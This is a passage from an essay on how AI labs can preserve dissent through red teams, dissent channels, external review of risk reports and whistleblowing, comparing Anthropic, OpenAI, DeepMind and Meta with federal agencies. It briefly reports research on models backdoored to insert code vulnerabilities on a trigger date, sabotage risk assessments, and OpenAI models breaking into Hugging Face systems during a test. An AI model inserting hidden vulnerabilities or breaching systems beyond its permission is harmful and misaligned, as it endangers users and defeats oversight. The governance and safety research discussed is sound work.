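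Micah Zenko, who describes many such cases in *Red Team* (2015), advises using red teams sparingly, since constant criticism can disrupt an organization. His first recommendation, though, is to have the boss's support. This is a little discouraging for anyone hoping to preserve dissent, because leaders who don't want criticism need it most. A lab can get around this only partly, by fixing the team's powers while its leaders still support the idea.

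### Choices for a lab

The team's mandate should be in writing and should explicitly allow the team to criticize the house view. Otherwise, the team will probably start to favor faults it can report without annoying anyone, such as an error in a table.

The team's reporting line matters most when it finds a fault that is expensive to fix. If the team's lead reports to the executive in charge of launching models, that executive controls the lead's pay and the team's budget for the next year. An independent director isn't responsible for launches, but one who meets the team only four times a year may not notice that colleagues are excluding it. The lab could have an executive manage the team day to day but allow only the board to dismiss its lead or cut its budget.

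A team reviewing a risk assessment needs the same access as a devil's advocate. A team reviewing the strategy needs more sensitive documents, including revenue forecasts and any evidence leadership has about how rivals would respond if the lab paused. Security is a good reason to keep the team small, but not to withhold those documents from all of its members.

A sensible compromise is for leaders and the red team to each choose half of the questions the team investigates. Leaders who choose every question can keep the team busy with harmless ones, while a team left to choose alone may spend a year on something leaders will never act on. The team should also keep a list of any questions that leaders refuse to let it investigate.

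The lab must also decide whether to publish what the team finds. Publication makes a finding harder to ignore, but it may make the team more cautious. The team could write freely in an internal version and publish a separate one, and an outsider with access to both could check that they reach the same conclusions.

### Anthropic's second line of defense

Anthropic has a standing team, Alignment Stress-Testing, that reviews its risk assessments. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's lead calls it a "second line of defense". The first line is the staff who test the models and build the safeguards, and the team looks for holes in their work. At the time of the talk, Anthropic's policy required internal feedback on every report about a model's capabilities or safeguards, to inform the final decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The team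 was responsible for that review. The lead also invited anyone with concerns about Anthropic's safety practices to come and discuss them.

The team also runs experiments in which it deliberately creates or looks for models that behave badly, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In one project, it built models that inserted vulnerabilities into code when told it was the following year, and found that safety training didn't remove the behavior. The lead gives two purposes for this research. If researchers learn to make good arguments that an advanced AI is safe, they can test those arguments on the misbehaving models. If they don't, the models can help show people that the danger is real and that "it's worth pausing or taking some other drastic action".

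A red team that runs experiments has an advantage over one that only reads reports, because leaders can dismiss an argument more easily than a misbehaving model they can see. The lead of an internal team also speaks openly about making the case for a pause, which is notable because the company's house view includes an argument against pausing unilaterally.

The team's position could be firmer. Version 3.4 of the policy commits Anthropic to seeking comprehensive internal feedback on each Risk Report, focused on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, but doesn't specify which team should provide it. Leadership could therefore give the job to someone more agreeable without changing the policy. For now, Anthropic still gives the team the passages it redacts from public reports and asks whether the redactions are appropriate.

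### Two reviews of the 2025 pilot report

In 2025 Anthropic tried a fuller procedure on Claude Opus 4, which it had released that May. Its staff assessed whether the model might, on its own, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents their assessment and describes the exercise as practice for obligations the company might face later. The Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their reviews with it in October.

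Anthropic (2025) gave both reviewers the full text, including the passages it redacted for the public, which its technical employees could also read. But outside reviewers also need to know enough to find what a document omits, and that knowledge is harder to provide than the document. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) recalls that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and what kind of answers it needed. The project took about six months, much of it spent gathering information from hundreds of people.

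According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one and why. One assumption was that Anthropic had told METR everything about the model that researchers would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that they had a chance to notice anything false. It also arranged private interviews with employees who hadn't read the answers, to see whether their accounts matched.

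The interviews were the weakest part. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system, and METR could also approach other employees privately, but METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview could have exposed a crude falsehood that many people knew about, but probably not a mistake known to only one team.

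METR's written questions turned up a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that a certain kind of pressure on the model during training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic blames internal miscommunications that became clear only because of METR's questions. It revised parts of the report and says that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. An outsider may be better at catching this sort of error because colleagues tend to assume that someone else has already checked.

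METR graded each fault it found as minor, significant or critical. A critical fault was one likely to change the report's main conclusion, and METR found none. Of the 16 claims it assessed, it agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. But it complained that the authors hadn't made clear which evidence was essential, so readers couldn't tell what result would have changed the conclusion. It also thought they hadn't explained how they judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, and rated this a significant fault.

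An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant faults, while the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new. METR says Anthropic dealt with many of its original criticisms. But a shorter list could also mean that a company has pressured its reviewer into dropping criticisms, and readers can't tell which happened without seeing the earlier draft. METR (2026) later took a better approach when it assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published its review of the original version alongside its review of the revised one, with an appendix on how the two differed.

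The Stress-Testing team also accepted the pilot report's conclusion while disputing some of its framing. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and thought that more time could have resolved some of the disagreements. They published without waiting for agreement. This was a good decision, because a company that insists on consensus makes its reviewers choose between softening their criticism and delaying the report. Publishing the disagreement also lets readers judge it for themselves.

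Two reviews that reach the same conclusion provide twice as much evidence as one only if the reviewers worked independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a report badly understates the risk, and that a competent reviewer would accept such a report 40% of the time and a sound report 95% of the time. One favorable review should lower the reader's estimate to about 4.5% (0.04/0.895), and a second, independent one should lower it to about 1.9%. If the second reviewer simply adopts the first's conclusion, the estimate should stay at 4.5%. METR received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review soon after starting its own, so the figure in a case like this would be between 1.9% and 4.5%. Anthropic could easily fix this by holding back the internal review until the outside reviewer has written a first draft.

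The pilot also put little pressure on anyone. Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold that would have required such a report, and customers had been using it for five months when the reviews came out. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again planned to publish its sabotage report shortly after the launch. Neither case shows what would happen if a reviewer called the risk unacceptable the week before an important release.

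### Who may review Anthropic from outside

Anthropic now has written rules for choosing external reviewers. They must have significant experience testing AI for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and reasons to be candid. A team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies wouldn't qualify. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has had to approve it.

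These rules are strict for a small field in which many people know each other. They don't exclude friends or former colleagues, and excluding them might leave nobody qualified. The rules also can't remove the pressure on reviewers, who may not be invited back if they are too harsh. The LTBT's approval helps only if its members are willing to insist on a reviewer the company would rather avoid.

External review of a Risk Report is mandatory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each declare that the public version omits that much. At least 200 employees read the unredacted report, and Anthropic also expects that some of them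 would raise concerns if the public version left out too much.

As a result, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold without any outside review. It could also skip the review for a far more capable model if it published nearly everything, which makes sense because outsiders could then review the report themselves. The exemption for models below the threshold is harder to defend, because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, and that decision is one of those that most need checking. Anthropic says it is working toward regular external review and regards its current approach as an experiment.

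The LTBT could close this gap by using its power to request an external review. It hadn't done so for the August 2026 report when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared, and there is no sign that it has since. The blogger thezvi urged it to request one next time at the latest. The August report does include a review by Claude, which to its credit raised one of thezvi's own concerns, but this doesn't replace an outside reviewer. The LTBT may also request a private review, but outsiders would learn little from it.

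Another weakness is that the external review comes late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic has a further week to send it to the external reviewer, who then has 30 days to comment. By then the two people with the most say have already committed themselves. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, but the two executives would still approve the report before seeing the review unless they also waited.

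Since July 2026, Anthropic has also allowed different reviewers to read different sections, as long as at least one reviewer reads each section. This makes it easier to find the right experts. But an argument about sabotage may rely on a claim about security that only another reviewer has examined, and both reviewers could miss a mistake in how the two fit together. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole report.

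### Who controls publication

The new rules improve on earlier practice most in the freedom they give reviewers to publish. In 2025, METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its review to Anthropic before publishing. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. Anthropic had a veto over the spring 2026 review that criticized the staff survey, though METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports no redactions. A veto may still influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it.

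A reviewer under version 3.4 must keep confidential information secret but can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

| | METR, 2025 pilot | METR, spring 2026 | Reviewer under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the review mandatory? | No | No | Only if the report meets both conditions or the LTBT asks |
| Does the LTBT approve the reviewer? | Not required | Not required | Yes |
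| Anthropic's power over publication | Checked the review for confidential information | Could veto it | Can only require confidentiality |

Other arrangements are also becoming less restrictive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, none of which had the right to approve its publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, but warned that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. In a letter on Rep. Casar's website, members of Congress also asked Anthropic whether it would publish METR's findings on three incidents in full, and by what date.

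### A red team for the strategy

No AI lab appears to have reported giving a red team the job of attacking its house view. The closest example is again at Anthropic, where the lead of the Stress-Testing team has publicly asked what people think the company should be doing differently, and said that spotting its safety mistakes is one of the team's core responsibilities. The lead added that a suggestion to shut the company down wouldn't be very useful, having heard it before. That is understandable from someone sorting through many replies, but a strategy red team would have to take the suggestion seriously, work out its strongest version and say what evidence would justify it.

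External reviewers could do some of this work under the existing rules. Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it defends going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must describe how it compares with those competitors and what it gains by continuing. The external reviewer has to say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims, so they could dispute this part of the argument as freely as a test result. But Anthropic chooses reviewers for their expertise in testing models. An expert in testing may know very little about how rival companies or governments would respond to a pause, so the lab would need to add a reviewer who does.

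A lab could try a strategy red team without creating a permanent department. It might give four people three months, the relevant budgets and forecasts, and one question, such as whether its last three releases caused rivals to shorten their safety testing. To avoid repeating Team B's mistake, two should accept the house view and two should doubt it. Before they look at the evidence, they should write down what they would expect to find if the house view were right. If they still disagree at the end, they should submit two reports.

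## Getting a disagreement in front of those who decide

A red team's report can go unread, and an ordinary employee's objection has to pass through even more people to reach those who decide. She can tell her manager, but he may soften the objection or not pass it on. A dissent channel bypasses him by requiring someone more senior to read or answer what she wrote. Three American agencies have run such channels for decades, and their experience suggests that a channel can usually get an objection read but seldom changes the decision.

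### What the rules have to settle

Anyone who works for a lab, including contractors who test models, should be able to file an objection. Requiring several signatures would discourage weak objections, but it would also stop someone who alone knows a crucial fact.

The channel also has to accept objections to policy. An investigator can resolve a noncompliance report by checking whether the company broke its own rules, but that check can't resolve an employee's objection that a rule is bad or that the lab shouldn't train its next model at all.

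A written disagreement should go to someone who can change the decision but didn't make it. At a lab, that usually means a board member, since the chief executive will have approved most of what employees object to. The rules should require the reply to address the main argument and describe what evidence would change the decision. Otherwise, a note thanking the employee for her concerns would be enough. The deadline for the reply should depend on when the decision takes effect, because a reply two months after a release is of little use.

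The most expensive choice is whether to delay a decision until the objection gets a reply. Suppose a week's delay costs a lab $50 million, and one objection in twenty exposes a fault that would cost $2 billion if the lab found it only after release. Waiting a week for each of twenty objections would cost $1 billion and save $2 billion. If only one objection in fifty exposed such a fault, waiting would cost $2.5 billion to save the same $2 billion. A lab could make waiting more worthwhile by doing it only when the objection comes from someone who worked on the tests, or when the lab can't reverse the step, such as publishing a model's weights.

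The lab should keep the original objection and the reply, and set a date for someone to check who was right. Senior people often read summaries, and if a plan's author summarizes the objections to it, the summary will probably be gentler than the originals.

### A guaranteed reply at the State Department

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to contest substantive foreign policy, but not to complain about personnel matters or report misconduct. Their supervisors can't block a message. It goes to the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state on strategy and passes the message to the secretary and other senior officials. Under the department's manual, the office acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The contested policy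 stays in force in the meantime. The manual forbids reprisals against employees who use the channel.

By a widely repeated count, diplomats sent 123 messages in the channel's first four decades, or about three a year, which is very few for a department with thousands of eligible employees. Most of them may settle disagreements informally, or they may not think a message is worth the trouble.

In April 1971, American officials in Dacca sent one of the earliest messages, which is also the most famous. It protested their government's silence while the Pakistani army was killing civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed it. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger kept their policy, and Blood lost his post.

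Later groups were larger but had little more success. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but the Obama administration didn't change course. In 2017, about a thousand people signed a message against President Trump's ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. His press secretary said publicly that they should "get with the program" or leave. These cases are well known because the messages leaked, so they may not be typical. Dissent that succeeded quietly would be much harder to find.

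The message from the embassy in Kabul shows why timing matters. On July 13, 2021, 23 American staff warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after the American withdrawal, and urged the department to speed up evacuations. The Taliban took Kabul 33 days later. Secretary Antony Blinken said he had read and answered the message, and that some of its recommendations were already under way. But even the shorter of the department's two normal limits for replying, 30 working days, would have allowed a reply as late as August 24, nine days after the city fell.

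A congressional committee later demanded the message. Blinken resisted, arguing that employees would be less candid if they expected politicians to read what they wrote, but eventually let members see it with the names removed. A lab should expect similar demands from courts and regulators, and tell employees, before they file an objection, which outsiders might read it.

### A panel and an appeal at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

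The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, gives dissenters a more thorough hearing. An employee who disagrees with an established position on a matter such as reactor safety can file a differing professional opinion. A senior manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people, one of them chosen from a list the employee proposed. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and recommends a response. The manager decides and explains the decision in writing, and the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. When the case is over, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the case file.

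Letting the dissenter suggest a panelist makes it likely that at least one reviewer will take her argument seriously, without giving her control of the outcome.

The NRC also has a procedure for objecting earlier in the process, called non-concurrence. An employee who disagrees with a document that needs her approval can refuse to approve it and write down why. Managers must respond in writing before they issue the document, though they can still issue it unchanged.

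Michael Peck used both procedures. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, where geologists had discovered an earthquake fault offshore. He argued that the plant's license didn't allow it to operate until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive the shaking the fault might cause. After his non-concurrence failed, he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The plant kept running while the NRC considered it. The panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014.

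He filed his differing opinion halfway through 2013, and its case number shows it was only the second that year. The procedure is demanding, and a handful of cases a year is typical.

Dissenters sometimes get an independent review of their concerns. In the early 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, began to argue that the agency was underestimating the danger from cracked tubes in the steam generators of nuclear plants. An independent advisory committee reported in 2001 that several of his concerns had merit and needed more research. An AI lab might release a dozen models in that time, so it would need an independent review that works much faster.

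A 2018 study by NRC staff on reprisal and its chilling effect found that some employees who had raised differing views believed they had been penalized for it, for example with lower performance ratings or missed promotions. The study can't prove that managers punished them, since a low rating can have other causes. But Morrison and Milliken's theory of silence implies that the belief alone is enough to discourage others. These employees worked at an agency with written protections and decades of practice, so a lab with a new channel shouldn't expect to do better just by announcing that retaliation is forbidden.

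### A joint statement at NASA

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing, but mission managers declined to pursue them. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling that decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that managers had in effect required engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

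NASA afterward gave engineering and safety officials a line of authority separate from the managers who run its projects. It also wrote a procedure for dissent. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If she dissents, the two sides write a joint statement of the facts, followed by each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The document goes to the next level of management, and she can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. In an emergency, the two sides can argue the case aloud first and write it up later.

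Under NASA's rules, the two sides should resolve a dispute before acting whenever possible, but a project manager can proceed at risk if that seems best for the project. If the dispute is with one of the independent technical officials, the manager must tell the official's superior about the decision to proceed.

The joint statement would suit an AI lab because disputes about the house view mix facts with judgment. Both sides might agree that two rivals cut their safety testing after the lab's last release, but disagree about whether the release was the cause. If they write that down, a board member can see which part of the dispute more evidence could settle.

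NASA doesn't appear to publish how many formal dissents it receives, but one important disagreement became public. In June 2006 its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could again break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record but didn't appeal, because they agreed that the foam was more of a danger to the shuttle than to the crew.

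Discovery landed safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, because a launch with a 5% chance of disaster also usually ends well. He did, however, know exactly what his two most senior technical advisers thought, and he had to give a reason for overruling them. Neither was true of the managers who turned down Rocha's colleagues.

### Federal dissenters in 2025

These channels all depend on leaders who tolerate dissent, and in 2025 many federal employees found that their leaders did not. On June 30, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "declaration of dissent", signed by name by well over a hundred of them, that accused the agency of ignoring its own scientists to benefit polluters. Within days the EPA had put about 140 employees on leave while it investigated them, saying it had zero tolerance for staff who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda. It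 fired at least seven at the end of August, and several challenged their dismissals.

That same month the Federal Emergency Management Agency suspended some of the employees who had signed a letter warning that it was becoming unprepared for a major disaster. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was more tolerant at first. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called respectful dissent productive and met people who had signed a letter against his cuts to research. But in November the NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the letter's organizers, on leave.

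All of these employees published their letters, and leaders who punish public criticism may still tolerate private criticism. But private dissent had little effect that year either. In March, Reuters reported that more than 700 diplomats and aid workers had signed a letter, meant for the Dissent Channel, against the dismantling of the American foreign aid agency, USAID. The government closed the agency in July.

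A lab's employees have more reason to worry than federal workers, who have constitutional and civil-service protections that most private employees lack. A chief executive who welcomes objections may also leave, or may stop welcoming them once a rival releases a better model. A channel is therefore safer if the board must answer objections and the chief executive can't abolish the channel alone.

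### Having a say in the decision

An organization may gain little from dissent, even if it answers promptly and politely, unless its staff take part in decisions. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), the psychologists Carsten De Dreu and Michael West studied about fifty teams, first self-managed teams and then cross-functional ones. They measured how much minorities in each team disagreed with the rest, how much members participated in decisions, and how innovative the team was. Teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only when members participated heavily in decisions. De Dreu and West's explanation is that dissent makes people think more creatively, and participation lets them put the resulting ideas into practice.

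The studies compared existing teams, so they can't rule out that innovative teams become more tolerant of disagreement. An innovation such as a new way of sorting parcels is also very different from a correct estimate of catastrophic risk. However, De Dreu found a similar pattern in a 2002 study of 32 teams, where dissent was associated with innovation only if the team regularly discussed its goals and methods. The pattern also fits the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, in which some employees kept quiet because they felt that speaking up was pointless.

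A lab can't let everyone vote on whether to release a model, but it can involve dissenters in other ways. They could attend the meeting where leaders decide, question the people who wrote the risk assessment, and see a draft of the reply to their objection in time to correct it.

### Feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic seeks staff feedback on each Risk Report after subject experts draft it. The company sends the report and the feedback to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. They must then promptly give the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and the feedback.

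That last requirement is valuable because the overseers receive the criticism along with the conclusion. The Alignment Stress-Testing team has used this kind of review to put its objections on record. But the policy doesn't specify whether the board and the LTBT see the original comments or a digest of them, and nobody has to answer the employees who wrote them.

At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and all other staff with regular security clearance see a version with few redactions. Most companies would not risk sharing this much, and it allows many people to notice a mistake. However, Anthropic promises them the *final* report, so they may not read it until the two executives have approved it. They could still object then, but only after the decision had been made.

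The feedback can also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model, and they cover models that customers are already using. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy sets out the feedback procedure only for Risk Reports. An employee who thinks a new model shouldn't be released yet therefore has no guaranteed way under this policy to delay it.

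The executives' control has one important exception. The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, meaning that Anthropic justifies its own risk partly by the risk that other developers would create anyway. This reasoning is closely related to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Two bodies that don't run the company must therefore agree before it can act on a central part of its house view, and they will have the staff's criticism when they decide. The safeguard would be stronger if the policy specified who judges whether marginal risk has played a major role. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgment, they can avoid the extra approval by justifying the decision on other grounds.

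Staff have no formal role in changing the policy. The same two executives propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. An employee who rejects the house view would have to persuade one of the people responsible for it to propose a change.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

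OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", since leadership can decide without it. OpenAI says the group should provide a diversity of perspectives, but the leaders who most need to hear them appoint the members for one-year terms and choose the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who often disagrees with the chief executive.

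OpenAI documents the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. But the framework doesn't require the group to record how many members disagreed or why.

A board can lose a great deal of information when a committee reports only "we recommend deployment", because a unanimous vote and a narrow majority then look the same. Suppose the committee has nine members, each judges correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, and a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If all nine call it safe, the odds that they are right are about 2,000 to one, or (0.7/0.3)⁹. If five call it safe and four don't, eight of the votes cancel out and the probability that it is safe is only 70%. Members of a real committee share evidence and influence each other, so their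 unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than this example suggests.

OpenAI has published more about its safety procedures since then, but neither its main frameworks nor its August 2026 announcement adds a duty to record minority opinions. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the first as its foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Recommendations from the SAG, and from outside experts where appropriate, inform this justification. A dissenting SAG member could try to have an objection included as one of those conditions, but nobody has to include it.

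That July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI said it would take its review of the incident to both the SAG and the board committee. In August, Axios reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes new monitoring, training methods and security measures, and promises to update the framework to bring them together.

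The same announcement says that when OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved objection from an employee doesn't trigger a pause. Letting every objection stop work would be impractical, since anyone could halt the company by filing them repeatedly. But a lab could pause work over unresolved objections in a few cases, such as when the person who ran a safety test disputes the company's interpretation of it.

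OpenAI's newer procedures at least create more points where work must wait for someone's judgment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. A requirement to attach dissenting opinions would fit well there. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI says only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so the group's role in any particular one is uncertain.

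Outside assessors might give employees another way to raise a disagreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will examine its safety work from inside, including METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for dangerous behavior. But if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

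In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Companies have secrets to protect, but an employee who disagrees with the house view is probably less likely to be on a list the company drew up, and more likely to stay silent if the company will learn that she contacted an assessor.

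### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has published less about how its staff can disagree. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), internal councils review the company's plan for responding when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The framework doesn't describe any way for an employee to put a dissenting opinion before those councils, or any duty to answer one.

In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its work for military organizations. Time magazine reported in August that leadership had given them no meaningful response, according to four employees. A channel might not have persuaded leadership, but it would have required someone to respond by a set date.

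Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves the decision to a leadership team. After reviewers assess the remaining risk, the team can approve a model, ask for more information or require further safeguards. This published procedure also includes no route for dissent. Both companies may have internal channels that they haven't made public, but only employees who know about them can use them.

### The routes compared

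A lab could combine the best of the government models with little effort or delay. The dissenter and the author of the decision would write a joint statement of a few pages, as at NASA, and a panel including someone the dissenter had suggested would review it, as at the NRC. The board would have ten working days to reply. The lab would put on hold only decisions it couldn't later reverse, and any member of a safety committee could attach a minority opinion that nobody else could edit.

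| Route | Who must answer the dissenter | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | The Policy Planning Staff, normally within 30 to 60 working days | No |
| NRC differing professional opinion | A senior manager, after a panel's review, with an appeal to the head of the staff | No |
| NRC non-concurrence | The managers responsible for the document | Yes, until they have responded in writing |
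| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management, and if necessary the administrator | Whenever possible, but the project manager can proceed at risk |
| Anthropic, feedback on a Risk Report | Nobody, though the board and the LTBT receive the feedback | The report's approval comes after feedback, but its models may already be in use |
| OpenAI, SAG recommendation | Nobody, though leadership must approve or reject the recommendation | Normally for the SAG's review, but leadership can decide without it |
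| Google DeepMind, council review | Nobody, under the published framework | No provision for waiting on a dissent |
| Meta, leadership review | Nobody, under the published framework | No provision for waiting on a dissent |

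## Reporting breaches without being punished

Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees anonymously report breaches of the company's own safety rules, and both forbid retaliation against people who do. These policies are much less useful to an employee who thinks the rules themselves are wrong, because an investigator who finds that the company followed its rules will close the case without considering her objection.

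In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to protect people who report potential noncompliance. An employee who says in a meeting that the company should cancel its next training run hasn't reported any noncompliance, so the promise doesn't clearly cover her.

An employee can only report a breach of something the policy requires. Anthropic describes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work, as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing a goal isn't in itself a breach. A company also can't breach a commitment it has removed. Anthropic used to promise to keep its own risk acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its policy allows the company to change the policy, so staff who objected when it dropped that promise had no breach to report.

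Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an anonymous line for reporting noncompliance, a general forum for concerns, and a route for emergencies. A critic of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) could use the forum, but the RSP's duty to investigate applies only to reports of noncompliance.

### Following one report through Anthropic

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic learns that a safeguard described in the last Risk Report has been switched off for six weeks. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires the company to keep its practices in line with the report, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. She suspects nobody is tracking this deviation.

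If she mentions it to her manager over lunch, he may have the safeguard running again by the afternoon, which is a good result for a minor slip. But the board may never hear about it, and there will be no investigation unless she files a report, either under her name or anonymously. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a platform from the compliance company NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that advises AI employees and campaigns for labs to publish their reporting policies.

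Someone reporting a breach at Anthropic can send the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to another recipient, and the options include at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, take corrective action if it substantiates the report, and document what it found. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, including those the company rejected. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

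Including the rejected reports is a good rule because a director might notice that the company had dismissed three reports about the same safeguard. However, the RSP sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and it doesn't require Anthropic to tell the engineer the findings or to tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust about her report.

The RSO also interprets the policy and approves model releases, which makes the RSO an awkward judge of reported breaches. In the engineer's case, the RSO might decide there was no breach because the next Risk Report would disclose the gap. That could be a fair reading of the policy, but the RSO would be ruling on a lapse in work the RSO oversees.

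Anthropic has changed who receives reports:

| Version | Usual recipient | Recipient if the report concerns the RSO |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 | The RSO | One or more board members |
| Reporting policy published in December 2025 | The RSO | Anthropic's president |
| RSP 3.4, July 2026 | The RSO or an alternative, including an executive who doesn't report to the RSO | At least one board member |

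The current rules probably date from the RSP's rewrite in February 2026, since its changelog records no later change to them. The choice of recipient is an improvement, but the rule for reports about the RSO has changed less than the table suggests, because the board included both Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Version 3.4 would still allow either of them to be the only director who receives a report about the RSO. The chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports together, so Anthropic should name a director who doesn't work for the company as the recipient.

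About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check that every report led to an investigation, but the review doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were right.

### OpenAI separates misconduct from safety concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its reporting policy. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but it referred concerns about business or policy decisions, including strategy and product launches, to the teams responsible for them. The people planning a launch could therefore end up handling an employee's objection to it.

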